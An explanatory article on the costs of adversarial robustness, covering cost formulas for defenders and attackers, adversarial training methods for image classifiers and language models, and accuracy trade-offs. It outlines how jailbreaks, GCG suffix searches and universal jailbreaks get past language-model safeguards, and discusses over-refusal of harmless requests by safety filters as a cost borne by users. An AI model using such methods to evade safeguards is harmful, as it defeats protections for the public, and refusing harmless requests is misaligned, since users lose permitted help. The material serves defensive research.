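# The costs of robust AI models to defenders and to attackers

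## What defenders and attackers each pay for

A machine learning model is robust if it keeps working as intended while someone deliberately tries to make it fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first such attacks to 1988 and mentions work from 2004 on getting junk mail past spam filters. Developers now have several ways to make a model harder to manipulate, but each one uses more computing power, reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, makes the model refuse some harmless requests, or slows it down. Attackers spend time or money looking for a weakness, and then a little more each time they use it.

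### Attacks on image classifiers and on language models

Researchers developed most of the theory by studying image classifiers, models that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph of a panda and gave it to GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google. The model labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), although a person sees no difference between the two. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the change to each pixel was too small for a standard 8-bit image file to record.

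The altered panda is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. To make one, the attacker calculates whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would increase the model's error, then changes every pixel by the same tiny amount in the direction that does. Each change has little effect alone, but the effects add up across many thousands of pixels. The calculation takes very little compute because it needs only one backward pass through the network, an operation that training repeats millions of times. An attacker who cannot see inside the target model can often make the image using a different model and still fool the target.

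Language models are manipulated in a different way, through jailbreaks. Developers train a model that has learned chemistry to refuse to help make poison gas, though it can still help with homework. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets it to give help its safeguards should block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) mentions very long prompts and oddly capitalised text as techniques that have worked. The same post describes a common defence, the safety classifier, an automated filter that reads prompts or responses and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic trained its filter using a written list of allowed and forbidden content, which allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

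Some attacks work far beyond the case they were devised for. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful questions in a domain. Vassilev and colleagues describe a counterpart for image classifiers, a single pattern of tiny changes that causes errors when added to most images. Whether an attack can be reused in this way greatly affects the attacker's costs.

### Accuracy and error rates

Judging a defended image classifier requires two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a specified attack has altered them, within a stated limit on how much any pixel may change. A robust accuracy figure is meaningful only if the attack and the limit are known. A weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the field has a history of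 published defences that stronger attacks soon broke.

Defended models tend to do worse than undefended ones on clean images. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) collects publicly available classifiers for two standard image collections. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of very small pictures, clean accuracy averaged 94.02% for 12 undefended models and 87.72% for 66 defended ones. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, the averages were 75.78% for undefended models and 71.66% for defended ones. Because the averages cover different models from different research groups, the gaps of roughly six and four points are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its exact size.

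A safety classifier decides whether to block each request, and it can make two kinds of error: flagging a harmless request (a false positive) or letting a harmful one through (a false negative). Most classifiers give each request a score and block those above some threshold, so a developer who lowers the threshold to catch more attacks will also block more harmless requests.

Anthropic tested an improved version of its filter on both jailbreaking prompts and ordinary conversations. The filter reduced the share of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaking prompts that got past the model from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The 4.4% figure may understate how often real attacks would succeed, because Anthropic generated the prompts itself and a determined attacker would adapt to whatever the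 filter blocks.

### Fixed and marginal costs

Both sides pay some costs once and others again and again. Two short formulas separate them:

Defender's total cost = F_D + c × V

Attacker's total cost = F_A + a × n

F_D is the defender's fixed cost, such as the computing power for training a more robust model or building a filter. V is the number of ordinary requests, and c is the extra cost that the defence adds to each. The defender bears this cost on all ordinary traffic, c × V in total, because it does not know beforehand which requests are harmful and has to check everything. F_A is the attacker's cost of finding an attack that works, n is the number of times the attacker uses it, and a is the cost of each use.

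This way of counting comes from the economics of computer crime. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes targeted attacks, which take effort for every victim, from scalable ones, whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims, so that a is close to zero. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a related formula for criminals who want money, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the one-time cost of finding the weakness and developing an exploit for it.

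The formulas can be illustrated with invented round numbers. Suppose a developer answers 100 million requests a day at a computing cost of $0.002 each, or $200,000 in total. A filter adds 1% to that, or $2,000 a day. Ten of the requests come from an attacker with a working jailbreak, and the filter stops all ten. The developer has paid $200 for each harmful request stopped, and the other 99,999,990 requests it paid to check were harmless.

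If the attacker spent $1,000 to find the jailbreak and pays the ordinary $0.002 per use, ten uses a day cost two cents. On running costs alone, the defender outspends the attacker by 100,000 to 1. The ratio is much lower when fixed costs are included. Over a year, the defender spends $1.73 million, including $1 million to build the filter, and the attacker spends about $1,007, a ratio of roughly 1,700 to 1.

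Neither ratio is enough to tell who is winning, because if the filter stops the jailbreak, the attacker gets nothing for the two cents and must pay F_A again. If each successful use is worth $50 to the attacker, ten uses a day repay the $1,000 search in two days without a filter. If the filter raises the cost of the search to $100,000, repayment takes 200 days. If the developer then finds and closes the gap after 30 days, the attacker has taken in $15,000 and lost about $85,000, while the developer has spent $60,000 on running the filter. Whether that money was well spent depends on how much harm the attacks would have done, which the developer must weigh when choosing how much defence to buy.

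### Who bears the defender's costs

The term "defender" covers several parties. The developer trains and runs the model. A customer may be a company that builds its own product on the model and pays by the amount of text the model processes. The end user may be a student or a nurse who doesn't know that a filter exists.

The developer pays for training compute, at least until it can recover the money through prices. The main method for making a model robust is adversarial training, in which the developer generates attacked inputs during training so that the model learns to resist them. Generating them adds computation to each step. Vassilev and colleagues warn that the method may become prohibitively expensive for models that combine text, images and other kinds of data, as the number of combinations grows. The cost of training compute is part of F_D in the formulas because it does not rise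 with traffic, though a developer that replaces its model every few months pays it again each time.

Lost clean accuracy is harder to classify. Training causes it, but it affects people only when the model is in use and gives wrong answers that an undefended model would have got right. It therefore belongs in c, and it falls on users and on customers whose products depend on the answers. Based on the CIFAR-10 averages above, a defended model makes about six more errors per hundred ordinary images.

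Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a harmless request, and the person who asked bears the loss. In the invented example, a filter that wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless requests would block about 100,000 a day, or 10,000 for each attack it stopped. If each mistake wasted ten cents' worth of a user's time, users would lose $10,000 a day. That is five times the filter's computing bill, but none of it would appear in the developer's accounts.

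Safeguards sometimes cost users money as well. According to its help pages, Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output if they were stopped by its classifiers for biology, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) or frontier model development. The company says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and it chose these categories because they had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. It does not charge for requests in other categories that are blocked before any output. When a filter cuts off an answer midway, the user pays for the prompt and the text produced up to that point.

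A charge of this kind raises the attacker's costs, mainly F_A, because someone searching for a jailbreak is blocked many times before finding one that works. Users whom the filter blocks by mistake also pay it. Some customers set up a fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic then charges for the fallback answer, and also for the original refusal if it came midway through a response or fell into one of the billed categories. Customers also have programming work to do. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says their software must remove or rephrase the offending message, or clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals will continue.

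Run-time compute and delay are the last of the four main costs. The developer pays for the hardware and passes on what it can to paying customers, while everyone who uses the system waits for the checks. Anthropic's improved filter needed 23.7% more computing power than the unguarded model. At the invented prices above, the extra computing power would cost $47,400 a day instead of $2,000. An earlier prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic judged that it cost too much to run and refused too many harmless questions, and that such a system might not be practical to deploy.

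### The claim that attackers have the advantage

People who work on AI security often say that attacking is cheap and defending is expensive. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) gives figures for automated program repair, in which a language model reads a bug report and writes a fix. An attacker can submit a false report to make the model write insecure code. Generating such a report cost about $0.0003 on average. The most successful filter caught 47% of the false reports and cost about $0.0027 per report checked, roughly nine times as much. Each repair attempt cost a further $0.87 on average, and 90% of the false reports led to the kind of change the attacker wanted. The paper concludes that the imbalance "structurally favors attackers".

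The comparison is useful, but it covers only part of the two formulas. The $0.0003 is a, the cost of one more report from a procedure that already worked. It excludes F_A, the effort of designing that procedure. The comparison also understates the defender's cost, because it counts only one check for each false report, whereas a real project would have to check every honest report too. Correcting both omissions could raise or lower the ratio.

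*Security, Cybercrime and Scale* gives reasons to doubt the general claim. Criminals who target internet users must expect a profit, and their gains are limited and their costs are real, so many technically possible attacks never make economic sense. Carlini and colleagues add that breaking into a program with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper than breaking into one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers have mostly left little-used software alone. They expect this protection to weaken because language models can take over much of the search and lower F_A.

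In terms of the formulas, the asymmetry claim is that F_A is small, a is close to zero, and c × V is large because V is large. Each part of this claim should be tested separately. Evaluators now try to measure F_A. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates in dollars what an attacker would spend before finding a universal jailbreak for a given model.

The value of n also matters, and it varies enormously with the attacker's purpose. A fraudster can spread the cost of one jailbreak over a million messages, so a tenfold increase in F_A may not be a deterrent. Someone who wants instructions for a single chemical weapon may need the jailbreak for only a handful of questions. F_A is then almost the whole cost, and a defence that multiplies it could make the attack unaffordable. But this attacker is not seeking a profit and may be willing to take a loss, so defenders cannot assume that making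 the attack unprofitable will prevent it.

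## The computing cost of adversarial training

Adversarial training costs more than ordinary training because the developer must compute a fresh attack on every training example each time the model sees it. The standard method for image classifiers comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote its aim as a single formula:

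min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label and θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, chosen from a set S of permitted changes, usually all those that move no pixel by more than a fixed limit ε. E is the average over the training data. The inner part of the formula is the attack, which searches for the permitted change that increases the loss most. The outer part is the training, which adjusts the weights to make the resulting loss as small as possible. If the loss under the worst change were close to zero for every image, no permitted change could fool the model. This guarantee would not cover changes outside S.

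### How one training step works

The developer approximates the worst change with projected gradient descent (PGD), a search in small steps, because no equation gives it directly. For the small pictures in CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels and used seven PGD steps of two levels each.

The developer starts the search by adding random noise, within the limit, to a copy of the image. A forward pass runs this copy through the network to compute the loss. A backward pass then computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The developer moves each pixel two levels in the direction that raises the loss, then brings any pixel more than eight levels from its original value back within that limit, which is the "projection" in the method's name. These directions change as the image changes, so the developer repeats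 both passes and the pixel adjustment six more times. The developer then trains the network on the finished image, using one more forward and backward pass to find how each weight should change.

Updating the weights makes the attack outdated, so when training returns to the same image, the developer starts a new search from new random noise.

The cost follows from counting passes. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per image. With K attack steps there are K more pairs of about the same size, so:

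Cost of adversarial training ≈ (K + 1) × cost of ordinary training

Adversarial training with seven attack steps takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. With the 40 steps that Mądry and colleagues used for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it takes about 41 times as much.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the original training code goes through them about 205 times. Ordinary training would therefore take about 10 million pairs of forward and backward passes, and seven-step adversarial training takes 82 million. An attacker who runs 50 steps from each of ten random starting points, a severe test by research standards, uses 500 pairs per image. That is a tiny amount of computation compared with the developer's one-time training run, although the attack often fails. The CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained still classified 45.8% of test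 images correctly under a 20-step attack.

The evidence suggests that taking more steps in training would add little. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They inferred that a model able to withstand PGD would withstand other attacks that rely on the same gradient information. This was a conjecture backed by experiments, and it doesn't cover other kinds of attack.

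Robust models also need to be larger. In the same experiments, small networks that could learn to read digits in ordinary training learned nothing useful from adversarial training and put every image in the same category. For CIFAR-10, the researchers made the network's layers ten times wider. A larger network needs more computation for every pass, both in training and whenever someone uses the model. Robust learning also tends to need more training data.

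### Free and fast adversarial training

By 2019, adversarial training required more computing power than most researchers had. One team had used 53 graphics processors to train a robust classifier on the much larger ImageNet collection, and another had used 128. The backward pass that computes how to change a model's weights can also compute how to change an image's pixels, with almost no extra computation. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to update both at once.

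But a single pass gives only one attack step, which makes a weak attack. Shafahi and colleagues therefore trained on the same batch of images several times in a row, strengthening the attack at each repeat. They made proportionally fewer trips through the data, so the total number of passes stayed the same as in ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 780 minutes, their "free" method with eight repeats took 785, and seven-step PGD took 5,418. Under a 20-step attack, the free model classified 46.8% of images correctly, compared with 45.8% for the PGD model.

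The free method gave up some accuracy. With two repeats, the model classified 91.5% of clean images correctly but only 33.9% of attacked ones. With ten repeats, clean accuracy fell to 83.9%. On ImageNet, PGD training with two attack steps took 10,435 minutes, compared with 3,016 for the free method, but produced a model that was about 4.5 percentage points more robust and 4 points more accurate on clean images. Shafahi and colleagues could nearly close the robustness gap by switching to a much deeper network, which took 2.4 times as long to train. The larger model also needs more computation to run, which offsets part of the saving in training.

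"Free" adversarial training was also free only in comparison with a slow baseline. Engineers competing to train ordinary classifiers quickly had cut the time for CIFAR-10 to minutes. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, applied the engineers' techniques to adversarial training and combined them with the attack that takes the least computing, the single-step method behind the altered panda. Researchers had dismissed that attack as useless for training because PGD could still fool models trained on it. Wong and colleagues found that it worked if the search began at a random point within the permitted range instead of at the original image. With one attack pass and one training pass, each trip through the data takes about as much computing as two ordinary ones.

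One-step adversarial training produced a CIFAR-10 model with 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes, while the original seven-step PGD code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Most of the speedup came from a faster training schedule, lower-precision arithmetic and a different network. With those same changes, seven-step PGD reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the one-step attack accounted for only the remaining factor of 2.8.

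The 45% target also favored the one-step method. Seven-step training reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while the best one-step model in the same comparison reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. On ImageNet, the one-step method took 12 hours, compared with 52 for the free method. It matched the free method's robustness but lost about 3.5 points of clean accuracy.

One-step training can also fail through what Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. The model learns to resist the attack it trains on, but its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero. When they left out the random start, the finished model scored 85.2% on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. Doubling the step size from ε to 2ε had the same effect. They suggest that with such settings the model trains only on pixels that are unchanged or changed by the full amount, so it never learns about smaller changes.

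A developer who checked only clean accuracy would not notice the collapse in robustness. Developers can detect it by running a PGD attack on a small batch during training, and stop training when it occurs. With early stopping, the run without a random start reached about 39% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 71%.

Both shortcuts still appear in recent papers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses the free method to avoid the overhead of full PGD training. *SORA* (2026) compares the free method with others and still treats catastrophic overfitting as the known limitation of plain one-step training.

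### Measured overheads

Actual training times can differ a good deal from K + 1, because the formula counts only passes, not the other work in each step. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, timed PGD training of a small network on MNIST. Each epoch, or full run through the training data, took about 5.4 + 2.65K seconds, so an attack step took about half as long as an ordinary training step. An attack step needs no gradients for the weights and no weight update, which may explain why it was faster.

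Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*, found a much larger overhead for models that find the same person in pictures from different cameras. On one standard dataset, an epoch took 20.7 seconds with ordinary training and 328.5 seconds with adversarial training. The attack alters a picture so that the model confuses it with pictures of someone else, and comparing pictures may add work to each step.

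| Experiment | Attack steps (K) | K + 1 | Measured cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 8 | 6.9 |
| Wong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Johnson and Rim, MNIST | 40 | 41 | 20.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues, person re-identification | 8 | 9 | 15.9 |

The figure for Wong and colleagues uses one epoch of the free method in place of an ordinary epoch, since both need one forward and one backward pass per image.

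Over the 120 epochs that Zhou and colleagues used, ordinary training takes about 41 minutes and standard adversarial training about 11 hours. Their own improved defence takes about 18 hours, which is 66% longer than standard adversarial training, though they describe the two as comparable. Under the strongest of their attacks, the undefended model's top match was the right person in 0.17% of searches. Standard adversarial training raised this to 52.3%, and the improved defence, with about seven more hours of training, raised it to 55.2%.

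Johnson and Rim's timings show the same diminishing returns. On MNIST, training with three attack steps took about 13 seconds per epoch, and training with 40 steps took 110 seconds. Under the largest changes they tested, the three-step model kept 72.5% accuracy and the 40-step model 76.0%.

Johnson and Rim also propose a method that needs no search. In the kind of network they study, each unit is either on or off for a given image, and the pattern of active units determines how small changes pass through the layers. The method uses this pattern to find a few sensitive directions and penalises the network for reacting strongly along them. An epoch takes 12.7 seconds, slightly less than with three-step PGD. The resulting models are as robust as PGD models against very small changes, but against the largest changes they keep only 60.3% accuracy, 12 points less than models trained with three-step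 PGD. Johnson and Rim tested the method only on MNIST and chose their model from 25 random starts, which the time per epoch does not take into account.

*TASER* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) also avoids the search, by penalising sensitivity in directions that lead away from typical training data. The developer needs an estimate of how the training data are distributed, and may have to train a separate model to get it. Kozyra and Reinert caution that their mathematical results do not put a formal limit on the model's errors.

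### How far more computing power can go

Cheaper training would matter less if developers could make a model robust just by spending more money on it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They fitted scaling laws, equations that predict robust accuracy from model size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images added to the data. These equations can show how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more data.

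Earlier record holders had allocated their training compute inefficiently. Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous best result with 20% less training compute and a model that needed 70% less compute to run. Their best model reached about 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, which was about three points above the previous record. By comparison, ordinary models correctly classify nearly all unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

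The same equations predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, however much compute the developer spends. Extrapolating so far beyond the data is risky, but the researchers also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off at about 90% too. Some of the attacks had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Part of the remaining error therefore comes from the test itself, and more training should not remove it. The scaling laws imply that closing the gap between 74% and 90% with compute alone would be impractical.

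In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) modified the model with 73.7% robust accuracy after training by suppressing small variations in its internal activations. This raised its robust accuracy to 75.3% without another round of adversarial training.

### Language models

Adversarial training is harder to apply to language models than to image models because text can't be changed gradually. A developer can make a pixel slightly brighter, but a token, which is a word or piece of a word, can only be replaced by another token. The gradient is an unreliable guide to which replacements might work, so the attacker has to try them out.

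The best-known search of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It looks for a string of about 20 tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. At each step it uses the gradient to list promising token replacements, tests 512 altered strings by running each through the model, and keeps the best. A typical search of 500 steps needs 256,000 forward passes for testing alone, compared with seven forward and seven backward passes for the seven-step attack on an image.

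A full search for every training example would take far too much computation. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, made adversarial training practical by keeping a pool of attack strings and improving them a little at a time during training. The free method for images saves work similarly by starting each attack from the previous one. But even five search steps with 512 candidates each require 2,560 forward passes.

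In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) attacked embeddings, the long lists of numbers into which a language model converts tokens before processing them. Embeddings, unlike tokens, can be changed by small amounts, so the developer can adjust them by gradient steps, just as PGD adjusts pixels. Ten attack steps then take ten forward and ten backward passes, which Xhonneux and colleagues describe as orders of magnitude more efficient than searching over tokens. They trained five models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the models became much more resistant to real text attacks, including GCG, which was not used in training.

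Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the network, by altering the activations that pass between its layers. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2024) reports better resistance to jailbreaks than the *HarmBench* method, again with orders of magnitude less compute.

In both approaches, the altered numbers usually correspond to no actual text, so a model can learn to resist these artificial attacks and still fall to a cleverly worded prompt. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) tested defended models against a range of attacks and counted a request as broken if at least one of them worked. By that measure, earlier defences failed on more than half of the requests. Mixing real text attacks with embedding attacks during training brought the figure below 20%, and training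 took about as long as with embedding attacks alone. The faster methods had therefore saved computing time partly by leaving gaps, but filling many of those gaps did not require full token search.

For language models, the multiplier also applies to a smaller share of total training compute than for image classifiers. Developers usually add adversarial training during fine-tuning, a relatively short stage after the model has learned from a large body of text. As a hypothetical example, if fine-tuning took 1% of all training compute, using eight times as much compute for it would raise the total by 7%.

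### Attack compute against defence compute

A developer cannot judge from the multiplier alone whether the extra training is worthwhile, because that depends on how much it increases the resources an attacker needs. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured both the training and the attacks in computing power, using families of language models ranging from roughly ten million to more than ten billion parameters. Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as recognising spam, where success and failure are easy to count.

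The researchers trained each model in rounds, each time attacking it, adding the successful attacks to its training data and training it further. They then attacked the resulting versions with increasing amounts of compute and recorded how often the attacks succeeded. This shows how much compute an attacker needs to maintain the same success rate when the defender uses more compute for training.

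One way to express such an exchange rate is:

Attack compute needed = k × (defence compute)^β

Here k is a constant and β measures how strongly the defender's compute raises the compute an attacker needs. If β is 1, a defender who doubles the compute for adversarial training forces the attacker to double theirs as well. If β is 0.5, a defender who uses four times as much compute only forces the attacker to use twice as much. Howe and colleagues found that attacks scaled better than adversarial training for every model they studied, which corresponds to a β below 1. At a fixed model size, the attacker can therefore offset each further doubling of the defender's compute by less than doubling their own.

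Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. When trained adversarially, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but each example took so much more compute to process that they used more compute overall.

Howe and colleagues nevertheless suggest that larger, adversarially trained models might give defenders the advantage in the long run. An attacker who searches on the target model also needs more compute as the model grows, since every candidate string must pass through it. If a growing model increases the attacker's compute faster than the defender's, the advantage could eventually shift to the defender even though β is below 1 at each fixed size. This is an extrapolation, and an attacker might avoid the extra compute by searching on a smaller model and hoping that the attack also works on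 the larger one.

The exchange rate also doesn't account for how often each side must do its computation. A developer does adversarial training once per model, and everyone who uses the model benefits. If attackers need a new search for every message, their total computation grows with each message while the developer's stays fixed, so adversarial training may still be worthwhile when β is below 1. A universal jailbreak removes that advantage, because the attacker also needs to search only once.

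## The loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs

Adversarial training requires more computing power and also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured this loss in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* by training the same kind of CIFAR-10 network without attacks and with attacks of increasing size.

| Largest change to any pixel (of 255 levels) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the undefended network |
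|---|---|---|---|
| No attack in training | 92.20% | – | – |
| 2 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Training this network to resist changes of up to eight levels lowered its clean accuracy by 12.6 points. Training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images reduced the drop to 7.5 points, but it also lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%. On the easier MNIST digits, the network lost only about two points of clean accuracy at the largest limit on changes and none at the smallest.

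Researchers disagree about whether this loss is a fact about the data, which no training method could avoid, or a shortcoming of current methods.

### A case where robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues support the first view with an invented classification task, simple enough to analyse exactly. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numerical features:

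x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = ηy + random noise with variance 1

The feature x₁ is reliable but imperfect. The other d features are weak because the noise in each is far larger than the small shift η that carries information about the label.

Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time, and one that uses a single weak feature is right about 51%. But averaging all 10,000 weak features cancels most of the noise. The average is centred on 0.03 for one label and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time. Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy, so it favours the weak features.

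An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can shift each weak feature by that amount towards the wrong label. This moves the average from 0.03 to −0.03 or the reverse, and the accuracy of the classifier that relies on it falls from more than 99% to less than 1%. The classifier that uses x₁ keeps its 95% accuracy, since a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

Some cleverer combination of the features might seem able to do well on both measures. Tsipras and colleagues prove that none can. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then:

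Robust accuracy ≤ pδ / (1 − p)

The proof compares two error rates on unattacked examples. Let A be the classifier's error rate when x₁ points to the right label, and B its error rate when x₁ points to the wrong one. Its overall clean error is

pA + (1 − p)B ≤ δ

The attacker leaves x₁ alone and shifts the weak features so that they look exactly like those of the opposite label. If x₁ was right, the altered example now looks like an ordinary example of the other class whose x₁ happens to be wrong. The classifier gives the true label only when it would have misjudged that ordinary example, which happens at rate B. If x₁ was wrong, every feature now points to the wrong label, and the classifier is right only at rate A. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore

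(1 − p)A + pB

Multiplying the clean error by p / (1 − p) gives p²A / (1 − p) + pB. This is at least as large as the accuracy under attack, because p is at least one half. Since the clean error is at most δ, the accuracy under attack is at most pδ / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the multiplier p / (1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has δ = 1%, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. The cap rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy. The classifier that uses only x₁ reaches this last cap. In this task, giving up four points of clean accuracy can therefore raise robust accuracy by 76 points.

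More training data would not help, because the conflict lies in the task itself. Tsipras and colleagues offer only partial evidence that photographs resemble this task. They trained simple classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave some weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the answer, while the adversarially trained one ignored every pixel whose correlation fell below a certain threshold.

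*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. On one of the fitted curves, the change an attacker needs to make shrinks by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. This may be because a model that has learned to tell similar dog breeds apart must react to small details, which an attacker can alter.

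### Choosing the balance with a weight

If some loss is unavoidable, a developer would at least like to choose how much to accept. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made this possible by splitting the errors under attack into two parts:

Robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted attack can push across its decision boundary, the line where its answer changes.

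A classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs can trade off against its robustness to attack. Zhang and colleagues imagine inputs spread evenly along a line. They divide the line into segments whose length is the furthest an attacker can move an input, and the correct label alternates from one segment to the next. A perfect classifier makes no errors on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can push every input into a neighbouring segment, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers "positive" is more robust, because it is wrong only half the time, with or without an attack.

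Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

min over f of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f is the classifier and x′ is a copy of the image x, altered within the attacker's limit. The first term penalises wrong answers on the original image. The second penalises different answers on the original and the altered copy, whether or not either answer is correct. Standard adversarial training has no separate term for clean images. In TRADES the developer sets the second term's weight, 1/λ, and a larger weight increases robustness.

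On CIFAR-10, with a fairly small network, Zhang and colleagues measured what different weights buy:

| Weight (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

In TRADES, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a much larger loss of clean accuracy as the weight on robustness rises. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 gained about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, but raising it from 1 to 5 gained only slightly more than one. The better setting depends on how often attackers alter the inputs, which the developer has to judge.

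TRADES also improved on standard adversarial training. With a larger network and a weight of 1, it reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model. A different training method did better on both measures, so at least part of the earlier loss came from the training method.

### The case that the loss is avoidable

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the loss of accuracy comes entirely from the methods used to make classifiers robust. If images of different classes were very close together, a small change could turn one into the other, and no classifier could be both accurate and robust. To test this, they measured the distance from each image in four standard collections to the nearest image with a different label. They defined the distance between two images as the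 largest difference at any single pixel.

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels were 0.212 apart, while the usual attack can change a pixel by at most 0.031. In the other datasets, the closest pair was also at least three times as far apart as the attack could reach, after the researchers set aside a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

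They then proved that such a gap allows a classifier to be both robust and accurate. Suppose that every possible image of one class is at least 2r from every possible image of any other, and that the attacker can move an image by less than r. The classifier finds the possible image nearest to its input and assigns the input to that image's class. An attacked cat picture is still less than r from the original and more than r from any possible image of another class, so the classifier labels it correctly. It also labels every clean image correctly.

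The argument is also a reply to the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which applies when the attacker can shift each weak feature by at least the full distance between the averages of the two classes. The usual CIFAR-10 attack can move an image only about 15% of the distance between the closest images of different classes. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They also constructed networks with high accuracy and robustness on some of the collections, to show that neural networks can represent such classifiers.

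Their measurements support this conclusion less strongly than they appear to. The proof concerns all possible images, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured distances only within finite collections. In high dimensions, almost any finite collection is well separated. Examples from the invented task of Tsipras and colleagues would be too. By a rough calculation, among 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, even the closest pair with different labels would differ by about 4 in some feature, while the attacker can change each feature by only 0.06. Yet no classifier for that task is both highly accurate and robust, so wide gaps between sampled images cannot rule out an unavoidable trade-off.

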